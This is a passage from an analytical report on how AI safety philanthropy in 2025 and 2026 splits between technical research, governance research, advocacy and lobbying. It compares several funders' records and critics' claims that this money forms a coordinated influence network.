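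FLI takes no money from AI companies and names Anthropic among those it refuses, so its campaigns don't raise the same question about corporate money as Public First Action. Tallinn, one of FLI's five directors, is a past donor with a reported stake in Anthropic. FLI says the same conflict-of-interest policy applies to him as to the other directors.

### Paid creators and journalists

Grants for media are the hardest to classify. Paying a creator to make a video about AI risk is public communication if the funder chooses the message. If the funder pays the creator to learn the subject and leaves the content to them, the grant is closer to field-building or ordinary arts funding. FLI's Digital Media Accelerator is closer to public communication, because FLI said in September 2026 that it would give priority to content on the AI industry's "race-to-replace", growing harms from advanced systems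 and the risk of losing control of them. FLI publishes no grant sizes, so this report can't give a separate figure for the programme.

HITRECORD's $1m grant is a clearer case, because it pays for digital content that helps the public understand the risks and opportunities of AI. "Unmasking AI", another of the eight grants, supports an investigation into the AI industry. Its stated aims include raising public awareness and influencing policy, which sounds like advocacy, but it also resembles journalism because FLI has no editorial control over the reporting. If it counts as public communication, the Tarbell Center's journalism grants probably should too, since they also pay for reporting that the funder doesn't direct.

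Three more of the eight grants could count as public communication. One supports a faith-based initiative in Utah on the ethics of AI, one funds a programme of hopeful visions of the future, and one goes to an institute that studies family life and wants AI to protect families. The eighth grant, for a fellowship that starts people on policy careers in Europe, is field-building. Manifund doesn't give the amount of each smaller grant, but the five smallest total about $1.8m and each is at least $129,000. Counting all the doubtful grants therefore gives a total of at most $2.7m, including HITRECORD.

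A campaign's subject can also be unclear. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, which found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Campaigners therefore have a good reason to talk about jobs and relationships instead, and Protect What's Human presents itself as defending relationships, values and the workforce. Counting only messages about catastrophic risk would exclude some of this advertising, even though the same group pays for it with the same aim of getting AI regulated. Classifying campaigns by what they ask for, rather than by the worries they appeal to, is more consistent.

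### The other groups, and a range for 2025

MIRI also received two large cryptocurrency gifts in 2021, $15.6m from an anonymous donor and $4m from Buterin, which together were more than nine times what it spent in 2017. MIRI was then a technical research group, so a database would list the gifts as technical funding. It turned to communications in 2024 and could since have spent whatever remained of the money on books, interviews and policy work, without a new grant that would record the change. The only MIRI figure used below is its 2025 SFF recommendation, which is a poor measure of its budget because most of the recommendation was a matching pledge.

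The totals below include ControlAI, PauseAI, PauseAI's American branch and the protest group StopAI only if SFF supported them, and PauseAI is not on SFF's list. The totals are therefore incomplete, much more so for grassroots activism than for public communication, because three of the four groups mainly organise protests or volunteers. ControlAI's spending could add to the totals for both public communication and lobbying.

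| 2025, $m | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Public communication: FLI's own programmes | 5.8 | 17.6 |
| Public communication: FLI's listed grants | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Public communication: SFF's recommendations | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| Public communication: total | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Grassroots activism: SFF's recommendations | 0 | 0.5 |

FLI accounts for 89% of the low total for public communication and 70% of the high total. Replacing FLI's high figure with the $8.7m estimate for its communications work would reduce the high total to $20.2m.

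The range for grassroots activism covers only Encode. If PauseAI, its American branch and StopAI had each spent $1m in 2025, an illustrative figure, the range would be $3.0m to $3.5m, still less than half of the low total for public communication. Each of the three would have had to spend about $2.5m to match that low total.

Spending is also a weaker measure of activism than of advertising, because volunteers and signatures cost little. FLI's March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development collected more than 33,000 signatures. FLI spent less than $1m on marketing and communications that year, a sixth of what it spent in 2025.

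## The estimates side by side, and what they say about funders' priorities

The seven cases cover different parts of the field and use different units, so averaging their percentages would be meaningless. The table lists what each one measures and the split it gives.

| Case | Years | Unit | Whose money | Categories | Result | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's survey | 2014–2017 | Dollars spent | Donors and AI companies | Technical, strategy, ethics, outreach | 2016: technical 71%, strategy 23%, outreach 3% | Guessed cost of company researchers |
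| Coefficient Giving's records | 2015–2026 | Dollars committed | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna | None published | Ten large 2025 awards: technical 45–61%, governance research 16–30%, field-building 21%, advocacy 2–4% | Missing grants, unrestricted support |
| SFF's 2025 round | 2025 | Dollars recommended | Tallinn | Recipient's main work | Governance research 33%, advocacy 28%, technical 23%, field-building 15% | Seventeen recipients with mixed work |
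| Pooled databases | 2005–2026 | Itemised grants | Donors and governments | Research directions | Field-building 43%, evaluations 13% | Government programmes, a few huge entries |
| Green-Lowe's headcount | May 2025 | FTEs | Any employer except government | Researchers and advocates | 3.6 researchers per advocate, US governance only | Job titles, a private list |
| Public filings | 2023–2026 | Dollars spent | Nonprofits, companies, individuals | Lobbying, elections | About $1.7m a year on registered lobbying by four groups; about $65m on the midterms | Narrow legal definition of lobbying |
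| Campaign groups' accounts | 2022–2025 | Dollars spent | Mostly FLI's endowment | Communication, activism | 2025: $7.6m–$29.1m on public communication | Protest groups missing |

Research gets more than advocacy in all four cases with figures for both, but the margins vary widely. In 2016, technical and strategy work together got 32 times as much as outreach. Coefficient Giving's ten large awards for 2025 gave research 21 to 41 times as much as advocacy. In SFF's round, research got only twice as much, and the two are about equal if every doubtful recipient counts as advocacy.

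The largest disagreements between the estimates come from differences in scope. Advocates make up 22% of the staff Green-Lowe counted, but about 6% if the total includes technical researchers worldwide. Field-building's share of the compilation of grants falls from 43% to 26% if a British government taskforce that mostly tests models is counted under evaluations instead.

Spreading a grant over several years affects single-year figures the most. Open Philanthropy's governance share for 2023 is 43% without a yearly portion of the CSET grant and 54% with it.

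Classification affects the advocacy estimates most, because the sums are small and the groups do several things at once. Reclassifying seventeen recipients moves SFF's advocacy share from 16% to 41%. Among Coefficient Giving's ten awards, how four recipients (FAR.AI, Epoch, MIT and Palisade) are classified accounts for the whole 16-point gap between the high and low estimates of the technical share.

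A better dataset may be on its way. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes an attempt, for MATS, to find every organisation in the field in spring 2026 and record or estimate its headcount and yearly spending. The notes don't include the results, which their writer expected MATS to publish in a formal report later in the year. The work relied almost entirely on public information, so it will probably miss many of the same private budgets.

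### Ranges for 2025

The cases overlap enough to support ranges for the whole field only in 2025. The funders in Manifund's bulletin gave about $566m that year, and FLI's programmes and grants add $44m, for a total of $610m. About $132m of this can't be divided by use, mainly because Longview, Macroscopic and AISTOF don't publish full lists of their grants. The ranges below are shares of the other $478m.

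| Use | Share of $478m | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 34–46% | Coefficient Giving's technical team, SFF, Schmidt Sciences |
| Governance research | 15–28% | Ten Coefficient Giving awards, SFF |
| Advocacy | 4–10% | The same ten awards, SFF, FLI |
| Field-building | No range | |

The range for technical research is the firmest. Coefficient Giving's technical team made more than $150m in grants, and the high end of the range is based on an assumed $200m. SFF adds $4.8m to $8.4m and Schmidt Sciences $10m, for a total of $165m to $218m.

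The other two ranges are less reliable because they assume that everything Coefficient Giving gave was split the same way as its ten large awards. Those ten leave out RAND and the Center for a New American Security, so governance research could well exceed 28%. The advocacy estimate is the sum of $8m to $15m from Coefficient Giving, $5m to $12m from SFF and $7m to $20m from FLI. None of these figures includes individuals' gifts to lobbying groups.

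Field-building gets part of the remaining 16% to 46%, which also includes security work, pandemic prevention and causes outside AI. Within advocacy, the cases support a rough range only for public communication, at 2% to 6%. Figures for lobbying range from $1.7m a year in registered spending to one person's guess of $20m, which is too wide to be useful, and nobody has full accounts for the main protest groups.

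### Four periods

By Farquhar's figures, spending nearly tripled from $3.3m in 2015 to a forecast $9.1m in 2017, while the technical share fell from 72% to 62%. The forecast did not include Open Philanthropy's $30m grant to OpenAI. Adding the whole grant to 2017 would raise that year's technical share to 91%, and adding a third would raise it to 82%.

A chapter by Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* helps explain why a technology company received the largest grant of the period. They describe a shift in influence, beginning in 2015, from the circle around MIRI to people in the effective altruism movement. The newcomers expected AI to improve gradually and thought its safety problems were tractable, so they saw more value in working with companies on real systems.

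The chapter also says that Musk and other donors gave OpenAI $1bn at its founding. But the $1bn was a pledge, and OpenAI's purpose was to build advanced AI as well as to make it safe. Counting it as AI safety philanthropy would make the 2015 total about 300 times Farquhar's and tell readers almost nothing about safety work.

**2018 to 2022.** Open Philanthropy's yearly commitments to technical safety peaked at $81.7m in 2021, according to the compilation of grants. It committed $3.6m to governance that year, about 4% of the combined total. Adding a fifth of the CSET grant raises governance's share to 15%. Governance funding grew quickly in these years, but it started so low that, apart from CSET, it remained a small share.

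The seven cases offer almost no measure of advocacy in this period. FLI's accounts begin in 2022 but give no marketing figure for that year. Muehlhauser's 2020 explanation of why the funder was cautious suggests there was little advocacy, but no one has measured it.

**2023 to 2024.** In the compiled figures, governance received 43% of Open Philanthropy's AI money in 2023, up from 4% in 2021. Governance grants rose by $14.8m over those two years, while technical grants fell by $57.1m. If technical funding had stayed at its 2021 level, governance's share in 2023 would have been 18%. Most of the rise in its share therefore came from the drop in technical grants, which may partly reflect the timing of multi-year awards and the shortage of technical grantmakers that Favaloro described.

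This complicates the usual account, repeated by Campos and Schiff, that the field moved a large part of its effort to policy after ChatGPT. They cite Open Philanthropy's rapid increase in policy grants, but that increase alone would have moved the share by less than half as much. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* also finds that the growth in non-technical staff accelerated around 2023. A straight line fits the years from 2010 to 2025 well, though, so the acceleration can't have been very large.

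Spending on advocacy grew from almost nothing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's spending and FLI's marketing budget together rose by about $3m in 2024, while Coefficient Giving committed $168m that year to technical safety, security and field-building. Campos and Schiff date the turn towards public activism, including the campaign for a pause, to these years. They are probably right about the timing, but the turn is not apparent from grant totals alone.

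Funding for both technical work and public advocacy grew sharply in 2025 and 2026. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building doubled to $351m in 2025, and three technical grants missing from its 2026 list total at least $240m. Over the two years, FLI tripled its marketing and Public First Action raised about $100m, which is more than all the funders counted in the 2025 ranges together gave to advocacy that year.

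Advocacy's share of 2026 funding depends on which total is used. With all of Public First Action's money included, advocacy gets 7.5% of the roughly $1,852m that funders planned to give, but much of that total may not arrive this year. The grants that outsiders could trace by 1 November come to about $607m, including the three missing awards. Adding Public First Action's $100m to that total would give the group alone 14%. Advocacy funding has grown many times over in dollars since 2023, but it is too early to tell how much larger its share will be once the year's records are complete.

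### What a small advocacy share can show

The share of money that each kind of work receives is an imperfect measure of funders' priorities, because some work costs more. Suppose a funder pays for ten lobbyists at $200,000 each and ten alignment researchers at $600,000 each, the upper estimate for safety staff at AI companies. Advocacy gets $2m of the $8m, or 25%. Computing costs widen the gap further, and part of Resolution's $160m award depends on how much computing it needs. A funder equally interested in both kinds of work could therefore give advocacy a 25% share, but a share of 2% to 4% is much harder to explain that way.

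**Funders prefer research.** The best evidence for this reading is the writing of the largest funder's staff. In 2020 Muehlhauser worried that a policy might turn out to do harm. He gave a different reason in a later post, *lukeprog's quick takes*, written while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was still in draft. He argued that most concrete progress on the worst risks had come from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes, on things such as that code, export controls on chips, the network of government AI safety institutes and some technical research. He thought public argument might be necessary but was only a small part of the work.

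Most of his examples are policy achievements, so the post is poor evidence that the funder prefers research to policy. It suggests instead that he prefers quiet expert work to public campaigns, which a split between research and advocacy can't show. An adviser who helps officials draft a rule on chip exports and a researcher who studies the rule could both be counted as governance research.

Staff backgrounds may reinforce the preference. The former Center for AI Policy employee estimated that the major funders employ four academic researchers for every advocacy expert, and suspected that these funders favour the kind of work and people they know. He didn't publish the list behind that ratio. A commenter under his post also suspected a financial motive, because some leading donors hold shares in AI companies. Tallinn doesn't fit that theory well, since he reportedly has a large stake in Anthropic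 but funded the most advocacy-heavy grant list of the seven cases.

Some funders want more political work. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, writes that the field still lacks the political and organisational infrastructure to protect its achievements. It recommended $100,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to run large polls, place stories in newspapers and coordinate messages among groups that favour safety rules. This is advocacy, but a classification based on the recipient's main work would record it as governance research. The sum is small, however, and the former Center for AI Policy employee found that Founders Pledge's AI recommendations exclude 501(c)(4) groups.

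Funders may have given little to advocacy because few groups could absorb the money, or because the law made those groups hard to fund. The law explains the lack of lobbying grants fairly well, but preference better explains the lack of money for public campaigns. The former employee estimated that the rules on foundations, donor-advised funds and corporate matching make about 38% of US giving unavailable to 501(c)(4) groups. Those rules mainly restrict lobbying, and a charity can still use foundation money to run a newsroom, publish a book or pay for videos, as FLI and MIRI do. The law also can't explain why public communication got about 17% of SFF's round while only one of Coefficient Giving's ten large awards arguably went to it.

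Open Philanthropy has also said that some organisations, such as policy groups outside the US, can do more if their money comes from elsewhere. A funder who holds that view may value a group's work and still not fund it. Grant data can't distinguish this reason from a legal restriction or a low opinion of advocacy.

The evidence on whether advocacy groups could use more money is mixed. The Center for AI Policy struggled to hire well, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund grew quickly in 2024, and the Public First network used more than $63m in a single election. Buying advertisements takes far fewer trained staff than briefing congressional offices, so an election campaign can grow in months, while a lobbying team might need years.

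*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models how much money the whole field could use well. In its base case, the money available in 2028 is 31 times the 2025 level of $0.22bn, but the field can responsibly spend only 4.2 times that level. The unspent backlog reaches about $20bn by 2032. Chuzeville says the model is a scenario, not a forecast, and his narrow definition of AI safety gives a 2025 baseline far below Manifund's $566m. The model treats a shortage of capacity as a problem for the whole field, research included. Such a shortage could explain advocacy's small share only if it were worse for advocacy than for research, and nobody has measured whether it is.

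Some of the money certainly exists but is not listed. Most of AISTOF's grants are unlisted, and according to Manifund, the only figure Longview has published for its Frontier AI Fund is that it supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. The former Center for AI Policy employee said that some funders openly say they might not report political grants.

Donors to lobbying groups often get advice in private conversations. In a comment on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, someone who knew part of the field recommended two lobbying groups and said that the AI Policy Network had money for most of 2026. The commenter thought some gifts to politicians and political committees would do five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups, and invited donors with at least $20,000 to send a message. The commenter also warned that the political gifts would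 be public, while gifts to 501(c)(4) groups generally would not be.

Hidden money can't have reversed the 2025 split, however. If all $105m from Longview, Macroscopic and AISTOF had gone to advocacy, which is very unlikely, the high estimate for advocacy would rise to about 25% of the $610m. For advocacy to match even the low estimate for technical research, individual donors would have had to give it at least another $13m that no one has recorded. The largest known gaps in the lists are Coefficient Giving's missing technical awards, so filling them in would reduce advocacy's share.

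Unlisted money is the weakest of the three explanations for the 2025 figures, but it matters most for 2026, when one 501(c)(4) raised about $100m from mostly undisclosed donors. Funders' preferences and legal limits both have good support for the earlier years. The share alone can't distinguish between them, and the best evidence comes from funders' own writing and from comparing a foundation with a donor who gives as an individual.

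### Starved of money, or a coordinated network?

People who want more advocacy take these figures as evidence that it is neglected. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), an individual donor argues that policy and advocacy are "much more neglected than technical research" among people worried about extinction from AI. The former Center for AI Policy employee called it a mistake to spend less than 3% of the field's money on direct advocacy. He also thought Green-Lowe's ratio of researchers to advocates was too low and that five to one was more realistic.

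Critics in the press and the technology industry describe the same money as a campaign to control AI policy. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict rules or a halt to advanced AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and puts the total at more than $1bn. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks and realise the benefits of AI.

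Weiss-Blatt's tally is the best on the critics' side because she names the funders and the databases. Her Techdirt article *2023*, on the year's "AI panic", put the money at half a billion dollars since 2014, mostly from Open Philanthropy, with smaller amounts from SFF, the FTX Future Fund and the LTFF. She left out work on nearer harms such as bias, privacy and lost jobs. McAleese excluded almost the same topics, so the two tallies may well use the same figures.

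The article also says that Musk supplied nearly 90% of FLI's funds, which was far out of date by then, since Musk gave $10m and Buterin $665m. In a later post, copied in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt noted that neither the $500m total nor a newer one of $883m included Buterin's gift, and that adding it brought them to about $1.1bn and $1.5bn.

That addition makes the tally larger but less accurate, because only about $391m of the gift was left after FLI's losses in 2021 and 2022. With that figure, the two totals are about $0.9bn and $1.3bn. "More than $1bn" is a fair description of the later total if it means money donors have set aside, not money that has been spent.

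The more serious problem is that the tally covers the whole field, including research on interpretability and on controlling AI systems, which few people would call lobbying, so it doesn't measure how much went to policy. As a rough check, the compilation's governance series, which probably covers only Open Philanthropy, adds up to $34m for the years to 2023. The CSET grant brings this to $89m, or 18% of Weiss-Blatt's $500m. If everything SFF had given by then, about $85m, also went to policy work, the share would be 35%. Fellowships could add more, depending on how the compiler classified them.

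### Think tanks and fellowships

The two sides also disagree about what counts as influence. Green-Lowe put think tank staff on the research side of his ratio. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a post on a finance and politics blog, quotes a news report that treats the tens of millions of dollars Open Philanthropy gave to researchers at RAND, CSET and the Center for a New American Security as part of a "sprawling web" of influence. Muehlhauser's classification is between the two, since he listed CSET under training and advice for governments and companies rather than research.

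Fellowships are an even clearer example. In 2023 the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit with funding from Open Philanthropy, paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Someone sorting grants by use would call this field-building. Green-Lowe left out government employees and recruiting organisations, so his ratio probably missed most of these fellows. The critics focus on them because a fellow in a Senate office may help write the law. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* extends the argument to journalism fellowships.

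The same ten Coefficient Giving awards from 2025 show how far the definitions can move the result:

| What counts as influence | $m | Share of the ten awards |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy groups only | 2.3 | 2% |
| All governance research and advocacy, doubtful cases included | 41.6 | 34% |
| The same, plus training | 67.2 | 55% |
| Everything meant to reduce AI risk | 122.9 | 100% |

Accurate grant records could support both the claim that policy influence is severely underfunded and the claim that it is lavishly funded. The advocates' complaint is mostly about groups in the first row, and Weiss-Blatt's total belongs in the last row.

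The critics have a stronger case when they treat policy research as a form of influence. Funders of an institute like CSET want officials to use its work, and the task force behind the Nunn-Lugar programme, which Muehlhauser took as a model, led to a law. But funders don't necessarily dictate what researchers conclude. A general support grant lets the recipient choose its topics and reach its own findings, and a fellow in a congressional office answers to a member of Congress.

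Dependence on one funder can still matter. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes an AI and biosecurity researcher in Washington who thought that repetition, with little evidence behind it, was pushing policy professionals to focus on existential risk. The researcher spoke anonymously to avoid losing funding. One anonymous source can't establish how common that fear is, but it has some basis, since Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of what the funders in Manifund's bulletin gave in 2025.

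Concentrated funding is weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign. Weiss-Blatt wrote that the movement is top-down and not grassroots, and the tiny sums for activism support her claim that it isn't grassroots. But the recipients want different policies: MIRI wants an international halt, while Encode backed a far milder California law. Campos and Schiff describe a shared culture, which one critique has called a near-monoculture, but also long-running disputes within it over whether to work with AI companies, whether the OpenAI grant did harm, and whether AI development should stop. Roytburg quotes Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, calling the field "more fragmented and less sinister" than the critics suggest.

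Adelstein also points out that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the risks the big donors emphasise. That fits the Seismic Foundation's finding that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI. This mismatch counts against Sacks's claim that donors' spending created America's distrust of AI. Sacks cites a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the US, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. A comparison of two countries can't show what caused the gap, and FLI, the largest known spender on public communication, had a marketing budget of only $1.9m in 2024.

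Election spending has made it harder for advocates to claim that they are outspent. In 2026 *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter, reported that one industry committee had spent more than $4.4m against Alex Bores, while the safety side had spent $602,208 in his support. By the end of the race, pro-regulation groups had spent nearly twice as much supporting him as the industry network had spent opposing him, so which side appears to have outspent the other depends on the date of the count.

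The critics' next total will probably be much larger. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) warns that well over $100bn in shares pledged to philanthropy could become available to donors when OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Those pledges cover every cause their owners favour. Chuzeville counts two sources of new money, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders, and values them at about $300bn together. After allowing for how fast donors can sell shares, how much they pay out and which causes they choose, he estimates about $6.8bn a year for AI safety from 2028. His model doesn't divide that money between research and advocacy.
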